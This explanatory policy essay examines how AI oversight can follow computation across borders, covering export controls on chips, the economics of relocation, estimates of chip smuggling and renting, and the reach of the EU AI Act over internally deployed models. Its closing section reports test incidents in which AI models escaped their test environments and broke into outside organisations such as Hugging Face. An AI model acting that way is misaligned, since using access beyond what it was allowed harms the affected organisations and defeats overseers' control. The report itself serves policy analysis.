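# AI oversight that still applies when the computation moves

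## What moves when an AI system moves

Governments oversee AI by setting rules for the people and companies that build and run it. These rules may ask for safety tests, demand reports or forbid certain uses. Each rule needs a connecting factor, the fact that brings a person or activity under it. For AI, this is often a place or a kind of equipment, because data centres are easier to find than code.

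A scheme scoped by location applies to things and activities inside certain borders. For years, American export controls on AI chips depended mainly on destination. An exporter needed a licence to ship advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still try to rent the same chips in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control arm of the US Commerce Department, issued the remote access rule of November 2026 against such "remote computing arrangements". A scheme scoped by infrastructure applies to whoever runs or uses a certain kind of equipment. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, is an example. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the order as requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable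 model. The order did not cover developers renting from a cloud company with no American ties.

Both schemes fail if the developer can move its work elsewhere. How likely that is depends largely on which part of the operation has to move.

### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the processing power that AI needs and the chips that supply it. Developers use it for training and inference. In training, they run a vast amount of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers, called model weights, until it performs well. In inference, they run the finished model to answer users. A large training run uses many closely linked chips for weeks or months, whereas inference consists of separate requests that different sites can handle.

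A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A count of FLOP measures work done, while BIS measures the power of the chips. Its measure, total processing performance (TPP), is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second therefore has a TPP of 16,000. The remote access rule starts to apply at a total TPP of 12 million, or 750 of these chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

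A developer could stay under a limit on chips and still exceed a limit on operations by running the chips for longer. At full rated speed, those 750 chips would need about five months to perform 10^25 operations, the total above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. In practice they would need more time, since chips rarely run at their rated speed.

### How fast each part can go

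Weights move fastest. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can send across a border in under 15 minutes. The developer also keeps the original, so it loses nothing by sending a copy. Money moves nearly as fast. *Offshore* (Nussbaum, 2023) compares AI to illicit finance because both move at roughly the speed of electrons and are hard to find or seize across borders.

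The largest AI data centres take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which draws on a database kept by the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) puts the shell of a data centre at 18 to 24 months in most American markets, but the average national wait for power at four years. Epoch's times are most likely shorter because it tracks very large, well-funded campuses, which can get power in ways that an ordinary project can't. Reusing an existing building can be much faster. The developer xAI says it fitted its Colossus data centre into a disused factory in Memphis in 122 days, a figure that the investment firm BOND repeats. A country with an empty factory and spare power could presumably receive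 a data centre faster than the averages suggest.

A data center's chips are easier to move than its building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the cost of a typical site at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. So about two-thirds of the investment is equipment that somebody could in principle fly elsewhere, if a powered building were ready for it and export licensing rules allowed the move. Buying new chips is slower, because an order for tens of thousands involves long negotiation and delivery times, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

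Some countries also could not host AI data centers in large numbers. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts of demand would use around 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of the UK's. Countries of that size can host a few gigawatt sites or a leading developer, but would struggle to host the whole industry.

Companies and staff fall in between. A company can change its legal seat within months, but some staff won't move because of their homes or visas. Users hardly move at all. A developer can serve them from abroad or stop serving them, as OpenAI briefly did when it cut off ChatGPT in Italy.

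### Building abroad, renting abroad, moving the seat

Relocation here means any move of computation, weights, company or legal seat that puts the activity outside a rule. The slowest way to relocate is to build a data centre in another country, which takes years and billions of dollars. Construction is also hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks when American sites are built, using satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and a regulator could do much the same.

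Developers may have reasons to build abroad that have nothing to do with regulation. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models what would happen if future data centres were built where energy is plentiful and the work reached them over digital networks. In the model, most of the capacity that shifts comes from the established hubs in the United States and Europe, and most of it goes to Canada, the Nordic countries, the Arabian Peninsula and Latin America. The model explores where data centres could go for cheap power and land, and it is not evidence that anyone has moved to avoid a rule. But it suggests that distance from the customer is a weak obstacle, and that a strict rule at home might only add to existing reasons to leave.

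Renting abroad is much quicker. Many developers already rent computing capacity because, as Heim and colleagues explain, data centres cost a great deal up front and are cheaper to run at scale. These customers work remotely, so they can change country with a new contract and a copy of their weights and data, without moving any chips. However, somebody must already have built the capacity and have enough of it free. This is a mild constraint for inference or a modest training run, but a severe one for the very largest runs, because tens of thousands of linked chips are seldom idle.

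It also matters who operates the data centre. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, gathered public information on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, some running and some only planned, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of them by value. The estimate is rough because it uses investment as a stand-in for compute and because the researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so the true American share may well be higher. A developer that leaves the United States to rent elsewhere therefore has a good chance of renting from an American company, which the US government can still give orders to.

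The third way is to change the legal seat while every machine stays where it is. Langdock, a German AI start-up, did this in 2026. In June its owner was an American company, Langdock Inc. By September a new German holding company had taken over all the shares (Steiger, 2026, *Langdock wieder unter deutscher Flagge, aber wer kontrolliert das KI-Startup?*). The same German subsidiary kept running the service, still mostly on American infrastructure, and it remained unclear who ultimately owned the group. Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026) called the move highly unusual. Langdock was hardly escaping regulation, since it moved its parent into the EU and advertised the move. But the case shows that a company can change its legal seat in about three months and for millions, whereas a data centre costs billions.

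Moving a company's headquarters to another country doesn't always free it from the first country's control. The start-up behind Manus, an AI agent that browses the internet and writes reports for its users, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It became a Singapore company in the summer of 2025 and laid off staff in China in the process, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December. Beijing then blocked the purchase on national security grounds, although the deal had already closed and the seller was no longer Chinese on paper. *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and the founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back. Chinese officials can't directly cancel a contract in Singapore, so presumably the buyer,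 the founders or both still had something to lose in China.

### Making a rule and carrying it out

International law gives a state more freedom to make rules for conduct abroad than to enforce them there. Lawyers call the first power prescriptive jurisdiction and the second enforcement jurisdiction. The classic authority for both is the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, had to decide whether Turkey could prosecute a French ship's officer over a collision on the high seas. The court left states wide discretion to apply their laws to acts abroad, but held that without permission under international law, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

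Ryngaert, in *International jurisdiction law*, thinks that the generous half of *Lotus* overstates what states really do. In practice a state that makes an extraterritorial rule, one for conduct outside its borders, points to some recognised link with itself. Three of these links matter most for AI:

- **Territory.** A state may regulate persons, property and conduct inside its borders, which covers any data centre on its soil.
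- **Nationality.** It may regulate its own nationals wherever they act, and states use this ground for companies incorporated at home.
- **Effects.** It may regulate conduct abroad that has a "substantial effect" at home, in the words of the Restatement (Fourth), an American summary of the law that the open casebook H2O reproduces.

Effects are the contested basis for jurisdiction. ASIL's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) treats them as part of territorial jurisdiction, and only where the conduct was "designed to have effects" in the country. Competition authorities have relied on effects for decades to pursue foreign cartels that raise prices for domestic consumers, and the United States and the EU clashed over this repeatedly in the late twentieth century. Ryngaert argues that an effect with no genuine connection to the state should not be enough for a criminal prosecution, partly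 because people abroad can't be expected to know every country's laws. A developer could hardly make that objection in a country where it sells subscriptions, but it would have a better case if its model was there only because somebody else had copied the weights.

Ryngaert also describes anti-evasion, a rarer ground for jurisdiction that closely fits relocation. It lets a state apply its law to a person who sets up an artificial arrangement abroad to avoid that law. In Ryngaert's view, it does not cover honest business between foreigners with no other link to the state. Using this ground would also require showing that the arrangement had no real commercial purpose, which is difficult if the computation moved to Norway, where electricity is cheaper.

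None of these grounds lets a government send inspectors into another state. Unless that state consents, the government can act only on what is within its own borders: bank accounts, offices, visiting executives, or access to its market. The EU used market access to apply its data protection rules to foreign technology companies, which had to follow them if they wanted European customers.

### One developer in four countries

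Suppose a developer has its headquarters and most of its staff in country A. Its parent company is registered in B. The developer trains and runs its models on rented chips in C, and its users live in D. Nussbaum imagined a similar case in 2023, with a holding company in Bermuda, an algorithm licensed from Ireland, a data centre leased in Brazil and profits flowing to a shell company in Guernsey.

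All four countries can make rules for this developer. C can claim jurisdiction based on territory, and can send inspectors into the data centre or cut the power. A can also claim it based on territory, since the managers and engineers work there, and on nationality if the developer is incorporated in A. B can claim it based on nationality, but only over the parent company, which it can order to instruct the developer. D can claim it based on effects within its borders, and can fine the developer or block the service. Richardson and colleagues warn against reading too much into such claims. Whether a claim gives a country control depends on enforcement power, on how far companies cooperate and on agreements between states.

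Some of the claims are also easier to escape than others. If C passes a strict law, the developer can let its lease run out and rent in another country. If B does, the owners can pay lawyers to move the parent company, as Langdock's owners did. To leave A, the developer must move or replace its staff. D's law is the hardest to escape, since the developer must either give up its customers there or defy D from a distance.

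Nussbaum doubts that hardware ties its owner to a jurisdiction. He points out that ships are enormous and easy to track, yet owners register them in Panama or Liberia to avoid costly safety and labour rules. This is a fair warning about rules that depend on registration, as B's does, but it has less force against C's rule, which covers any chips on C's soil regardless of where anyone is registered.

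### When a regime binds

A regime binds a developer when leaving no longer pays. For that the state needs to detect the activity, to have legal reach over somebody responsible for it, and to impose a consequence that hurts. Suppose that moving saves the developer an amount G and costs it M. Let p be the chance that the regulator finds out, q the chance that it can then make a penalty stick, and L the loss to the developer if it does. A developer that cares only about money stays put when

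p × q × L > G − M.

A $100 million fine has an expected cost of only $10 million if the chance of detection is one in two and the chance of enforcement is one in five. Doubling the fine raises the expected cost as much as doubling either chance, but if either chance is zero, the expected cost is zero however large the fine.

Some moves are easier to detect than others. Satellites can spot a new campus, and Meta's purchase of Manus was public knowledge, but a training run in a rented hall in C looks like any other customer's work from the outside. The cloud provider knows more. Heim and colleagues think it could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell large-scale training from inference and add up the compute, but not to check what data the customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

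Legal reach requires both a basis for making the rule and a person, an asset or an intermediary in a place where the state can act. An intermediary is a firm the developer can't do without, such as a bank or cloud provider. How severe the consequence is depends on what the developer stands to lose. D's threat to shut the developer out of its market would be serious if D had 400 million paying users, but trivial if it had 40,000.

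## Estimating how much computation would move, and how much has

Before writing a rule, a regulator can estimate who would leave to escape it. The condition for staying put in the previous section can be turned into a test for leaving. A developer leaves if

S > C + pL.

S is the compliance cost saved, and C is the cost of moving (G and M in the previous section). Here p combines the chance of detection with the chance of enforcement, and L is still the developer's loss.

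Suppose complying would cost a developer $1 billion, moving would cost $400 million, and the developer would lose $5 billion in fines and customers if the regulator caught up with it. Moving saves $600 million before accounting for that risk. If p is the probability that the regulator catches up, the expected loss equals the saving when p is 12%, and moving is a losing bet above that. At 5% the developer's expected gain from moving is $350 million, and at 20% its expected loss is $400 million.

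A regulator can lower S by making compliance cheaper, for example by accepting safety tests the developer has already done for another country. Export licences for chips raise C. Identity checks by cloud providers and help from foreign regulators raise p, while larger fines or exclusion from the market raise L. With the figures above, a regulator could halve the break-even chance to 6% either by doubling L to $10 billion or by taking $300 million off the compliance cost, though the cheaper rule would have to work as well as the original.

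C should be the cost of the cheapest way to move the computation, which is rarely building a new data centre. If the developer can rent computing power abroad for an extra $20 million, the break-even chance rises from 12% to almost 20%. C should also include the cost of delay, since a developer that loses six months to a move may lose customers to its rivals. The developer could also move only its training abroad and keep its offices and customers where they are.

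To estimate leakage, the share of the regulated activity that continues out of reach, the regulator would run the test for each developer and add up the shares of compute held by those that would move. A few companies hold most of the compute, which reduces the work but also means that one wrong guess about a large company could spoil the whole estimate.

### Where the compute is

Analysts often count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to do the same work. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which relies on customs records and estimates of domestic production. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, or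 roughly 3 million H100-equivalents. A developer leaving both countries would have to find its compute within that remainder.

Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI found from data on chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Users may be in a different place from both the owner and the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many of the systems in its database are available remotely, so their location doesn't determine who uses them.

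The location of AI computation can change quickly. In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed the sites where six large cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023. They found such chips in 30 countries, but H100s only in the United States and the Netherlands. Malaysia had one site, and its best chip was a 2017 model. Three years later, people in the industry think Malaysia could become the world's second-largest data-centre hub after Virginia. The 2023 list left out private clusters and smaller providers, and it counted sites rather than chips.

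Power and construction time limit how fast such a hub can grow. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) models the returns on data centres in different countries and finds that the wait for power matters most, ahead of energy costs and tax incentives. A haven with low taxes and light rules would therefore attract few data centres if developers faced a four-year wait for a grid connection. Data centres still go up faster in the United States than in most countries, but the Carnegie Endowment expects grid limits, permits and political opposition to erode that lead, while Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

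A new site also needs chips. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, and the US government can restrict where its chips go. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A developer can therefore move its computation out of the United States fairly easily, but will struggle to replace American chips.

### Threats to leave

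In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then still a draft. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the warning as part of a wider campaign against regulation. Within days Altman said OpenAI had no plans to leave. The EU adopted the Act in 2024, and OpenAI still serves European customers.

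OpenAI gave California's lawmakers a similar warning in 2024, saying that SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models, would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. The governor vetoed the bill, so the prediction was never tested. California passed a narrower transparency law the next year, and OpenAI and Anthropic both kept their headquarters in San Francisco. In the UK, the best-known threat to leave came from the messaging service Signal, which said in 2023 that it would go rather than weaken its encryption under the Online Safety Bill. Parliament passed the bill, but ministers said they would not use the disputed power until the technology it required existed, and Signal stayed.

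These warnings are poor evidence about S or C. A company loses nothing by threatening to leave, and it gains if lawmakers soften the rule. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects this sort of strategic behaviour from companies when governments compete over AI rules. The companies stayed, but that doesn't prove the original proposals were harmless, because California dropped its bill and the British government held back from using its power.

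Moving might not have helped anyway. The EU's Act covers models offered in Europe wherever the developer trained them, and SB 1047's author said it would apply to any developer doing business in California. A company would have had to give up customers to escape either law, and those lost sales would have counted towards C.

Abiri doubts that regulation drives developers away at all, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that investment flows towards regulated markets. The article also cites a review which found that environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. This is only partly reassuring, since a steelworks is much harder to move than a training run on rented computers.

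### Chinese developers on American chips

Computation has moved on a large scale in at least one case. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. Renting the same chips in Southeast Asia remained generally lawful until the remote access rule of November 2026.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises the Wall Street Journal's findings on the Malaysian part of this business. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is the main customer for about $2.5 billion of hardware that Aolani Cloud runs in Malaysia. It also reportedly accounts for nearly 70% of the business of DayOne, a data-centre company based in Singapore. Alibaba planned to use Nvidia servers at a site in Senawang. Malaysia has drawn more than $34 billion of data-centre investment, mostly from American and Chinese companies. Nvidia was worried enough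 about the trend to ask its cloud partners outside China to cap their share of Chinese customers, at levels from 30% to 49%.

Smaller developers went too. OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) collects press reports from June 2025 about a Chinese company that trained a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. In Indonesia, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech arranged to use about 2,300 Nvidia chips that a local telecoms company had bought, as the Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025. Singapore has often supplied the company and Malaysia the building. Megaspeed, for instance, is a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and others from data centres around the region, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

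The relocation test would have predicted this. For ByteDance, S was the value of chips it could not buy at home in similar quantities. C was little more than the price of a rental contract, and pL was close to zero because the arrangement was legal. The case shows that billions of dollars' worth of computation can cross a border within about three years. It is much weaker evidence that safety rules would cause such a move, since a developer that has to pay for some extra testing has far less to gain from leaving than one that can't get the chips.

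Investors reacted quickly once Washington moved against the business. In mid-November, with new American controls looming, bankers said lenders had halted about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has since tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *SemiAnalysis*). Both figures describe plans, and it is not yet clear how much Chinese computation has actually stopped or moved elsewhere.

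### Counting smuggled chips

Some chips were smuggled into China itself, in breach of the export controls. Smuggling needs to be counted separately from renting, because different people do it and different measures would stop it.

Public records give a very low minimum for how much computation has moved. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips over about six months. It also traced 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, between 2023 and 2025. Malaysian officials intercepted another $12.2 million of servers in 2026, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Analysts need a model to estimate a total from such cases.

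Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) contains the most detailed public estimate of how many chips have been diverted to China, and it uses two methods. In the first, Epoch added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. It discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up for undetected cases. In the second, it multiplied the estimated number of grey-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sold. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. The combined median is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

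The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch's central guess is 25%, based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If every allegation were true, 300,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of 3 million at a detection rate of 10%, but only 375,000 at 80%.

The allegations are also shaky. Megaspeed's missing chips make up about two-fifths of the export-side total, and Nvidia has since said it found "substantially" all of them in other warehouses. Epoch had allowed for the possibility that none of them reached China. On the market side, the number of chips per seller is little more than a guess, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 a year.

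Earlier estimates were somewhat lower than Epoch's but well within its range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone. According to Epoch AI, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that figure to estimate 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between these estimates and Epoch's is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch also took part of its market model from CNAS.

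Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't depend on journalists or prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, thinks smuggling could explain the gap of about $3 billion. But countries' trade records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, and the customs category for servers includes ordinary ones. The method can also miss smuggling. The smugglers in the Malaysian seizure had declared their servers as electrical components, which would have kept them out of the server statistics.

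### The 1.5-gigawatt estimate

In November 2026, SemiAnalysis published the largest recent estimate. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American rules. It comes from the firm's own model of AI chip production and destinations, which it sells to subscribers.

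*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeated the figure on 4 December and set out some of the evidence. Its main argument is that manufacturers ship many more chips than known data centres outside China contain. This comparison works well for a small country. A Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. Grunewald points out that Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so it would be surprising if the servers had all stayed there. The comparison is much weaker for the whole world, because nobody has a complete list of data centres. Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026 (*AI data centers*). SemiAnalysis may well have a better list, but outsiders can't check it. Chips can also sit in warehouses for months before anyone installs them.

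The firm's other public evidence comes from customs data. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Nanos and colleagues explain that much of this gap comes from recording rules rather than smuggling, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went next. They put more weight on prices. Servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers, and the trade was worth at least $11 billion in 2026. This is good evidence that many of them held AI chips, but it isn't enough to derive the figure of 1.5 gigawatts.

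SemiAnalysis's figure is in gigawatts, so the number of chips depends on how much power each one uses. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* converts it to as many as 1.5 million chips, or one kilowatt each. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, which would reduce the total to about 1.1 million. Newer chips use more power but also do more work. The result is compatible with the upper half of Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis's figure includes most of 2026, whereas Epoch's stops at the end of 2025.

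| Estimate | What it covers | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | About 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | Extrapolates from few known cases |
| ChinaTalk | Chips smuggled through 2025, in H100-equivalents | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | Builds on the CNAS figure |
| Epoch AI | Chips smuggled through 2025, in H100-equivalents | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Unknown detection rate |
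| Juniewicz | Malaysia–China server trade, 2024–25 | About $3 billion | One route, and includes ordinary servers |
| Nanos and colleagues | Restricted Nvidia chips in China by late 2026 | More than 1.5 gigawatts | Outsiders can't check the model |

News reports can show that smuggling happens without such a model, and the dispute is about how much. In late November 2026, one of Nvidia's most powerful server racks turned up at a data centre in China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

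### Counting rented chips

Lawful renting is harder to count, even though the customers had less reason to hide it. Cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers, and the host governments may not know. In December 2026 a Malaysian minister said the authorities lacked proper records on chip customers in the country, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026).

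*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, published in May 2026, therefore offers only bounds. It starts with the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that the main American cloud companies hold, allows for what American AI developers rent, and finds that Chinese companies could be using anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million. The top of that range is hard to believe because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's entire supply, including chips it uses remotely, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (90% range: 1.8 to 4.8 million).

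Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, which would be about 1.35 million of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million. If 660,000 of those were smuggled, which is Epoch's median estimate, Chinese developers would be renting roughly 700,000, close to the lower bound. This check is rough because the estimates cover different dates and are partly based on one another. But it suggests that by 2026 lawful renting gave Chinese developers about as much compute as smuggling did.

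Leakage is the smuggled and rented chips as a share of the restricted compute that Chinese developers would have used if the controls had never existed. "Almost half" is their share of what China has now, including Huawei's chips and those that Nvidia sold under licence, so it does not measure leakage. The 1.35 million H100-equivalents smuggled or rented would be a leakage of 27% if developers would otherwise have used 5 million, and 68% if they would have used 2 million. In the second case, the controls would have achieved much less.

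## Choosing what the rule attaches to

What a rule attaches to determines which moves let a developer escape it. Governments have attached rules on AI and AI chips to five main factors: the location of the chips, the home of the developer or its ultimate parent, the market for the product, the origin of the chips' technology, and the nationality of the people doing the work.

### Where the chips are

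Location is the easiest factor to check, since a chip can only be in one place at a time. American export licensing still partly relies on it. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, as Morrison Foerster explains. A developer can get around such a list by renting chips in a country that isn't on it, and BIS can only respond by adding more countries. A regulator also can't tell from a chip's location who is using it from abroad. BIS partly allowed for this by excluding many deals with companies headquartered in the United States, so the rule doesn't depend on location alone.

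### Where the developer or its parent is based

The remote access rule depends on the customer's headquarters instead. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will supply large amounts of compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered in such a country. The rule applies anywhere in the world, so a Chinese developer cannot avoid it by moving its work from Malaysia to Chile. It would have to move its own headquarters and its parent's, as the founders of Manus tried to do. BIS would then have to decide whether the new headquarters was genuine, which depends on tests of ownership.

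The rule was written to keep compute away from companies from certain countries, so it does not apply to a dangerous model from a country that isn't on the list. A safety regulator would need a different list or no list.

A government can also regulate its own companies abroad by attaching a rule to where a company has its headquarters. Richardson and colleagues point out that the United States and China both make their companies hand over data on request, wherever they store it. Among the foreign data-centre projects with reported AI uses in their dataset, American companies operated 56% by value and host-country companies operated 19%. A headquarters rule is therefore powerful for the United States but nearly useless for a country with no large AI or cloud companies. Unlike a rule based on customers, it also gives companies a reason to move their headquarters out of strict countries.

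### Where the product is sold

The EU AI Act is the main example of a rule based on the market. Its *Article 2* covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. Without this clause, a company could avoid the Act by running a system in another country and emailing the results to a European client. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these clauses.

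Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must document them, pass information to regulators and to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control as examples. None of these duties depends on where the training took place. The Act's preamble states this explicitly for copyright, so a developer can't avoid the copyright policy by training in a country with looser copyright law.

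The Commission's examples of how a model can enter the EU market include a download, a cloud service, a phone app and a chatbot on a website, according to the law firm Freshfields. Under the EU AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it. The representative keeps the technical documentation for ten years, responds to the AI Office, which is the Commission's enforcement body for these models, and must end the arrangement if the provider breaks the rules. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk. The representative gives the AI Office a contact in the EU, but doesn't control the model and may have few assets to seize.

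A developer has to give up the EU market to escape the Act. Weil's *are you a gpai model provider* advises American providers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much they sell there. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose $2 billion a year in sales by leaving, whereas the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million. If only 2% of its revenue came from the EU, a single maximum fine would exceed a year's EU sales, and the developer might well leave.

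Compliance costs are uncertain. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or as much as 17% of development costs. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, 17% would be $170 million, hundreds of times more than €400,000. Either amount would be far less than the first developer's European sales.

### What the AI Office can do

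The AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three, which grow more severe:

- **Information.** The office can demand technical documents and other evidence of compliance.
- **Evaluation.** If the documents are not enough, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and can ask for access to the source code.
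- **Measures.** The office can require a provider to comply or reduce a risk, and in the worst case to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the main rules, refusing one of these demands, or giving the office misleading information. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. But the first developer above might rather pay $300 million than accept an expensive safety measure, so the threat to take its model off the market matters more.

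All of this works best against companies with something to lose in Europe. OpenAI and Anthropic both have Dublin offices and many European customers. A developer with neither could ignore the letters. The AI Office may struggle to use its powers fully even against the large companies. Christoph calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

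### Models that never leave the company

A developer can build a powerful model and let only its own staff use it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. A developer might also keep a model in-house for good, perhaps to help it build better models. If the Act doesn't cover internal use, the developer could keep its European customers by selling them a weaker model and still avoid oversight of its strongest one.

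Article 2 contains two exclusions that favour the developer. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and models that a developer creates and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". The preamble also excludes purely internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

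Pistillo argues that the EU AI Act's scientific exclusion is narrow. The Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products, and a company that uses a model to build its next commercial model is probably doing product research. The exclusion for testing a system ends when the company puts it into service, which the Act defines to include supplying it for the company's "own use in the Union". On this view, giving the model to staff as a working tool may end the exclusion. *Recital 97* adds that a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service, and that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

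These arguments are decent but weaker for a developer outside Europe. If staff use an internal model only in San Francisco, it is hard to see how that is use in the Union. The Commission would need another link to the Union, such as evidence that the model was essential to a service that Europeans buy. A recital can help a court interpret the Act but can't override its articles.

Yew and colleagues expect some companies to stretch the research exemption. They compare it to the research exemption that Japan used to kill about 330 whales a year under the international whaling rules.

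### The planned investigations

Several incidents have made this dispute urgent. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Google reported a similar incident with a Gemini model in September, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that OpenAI's technical report found that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

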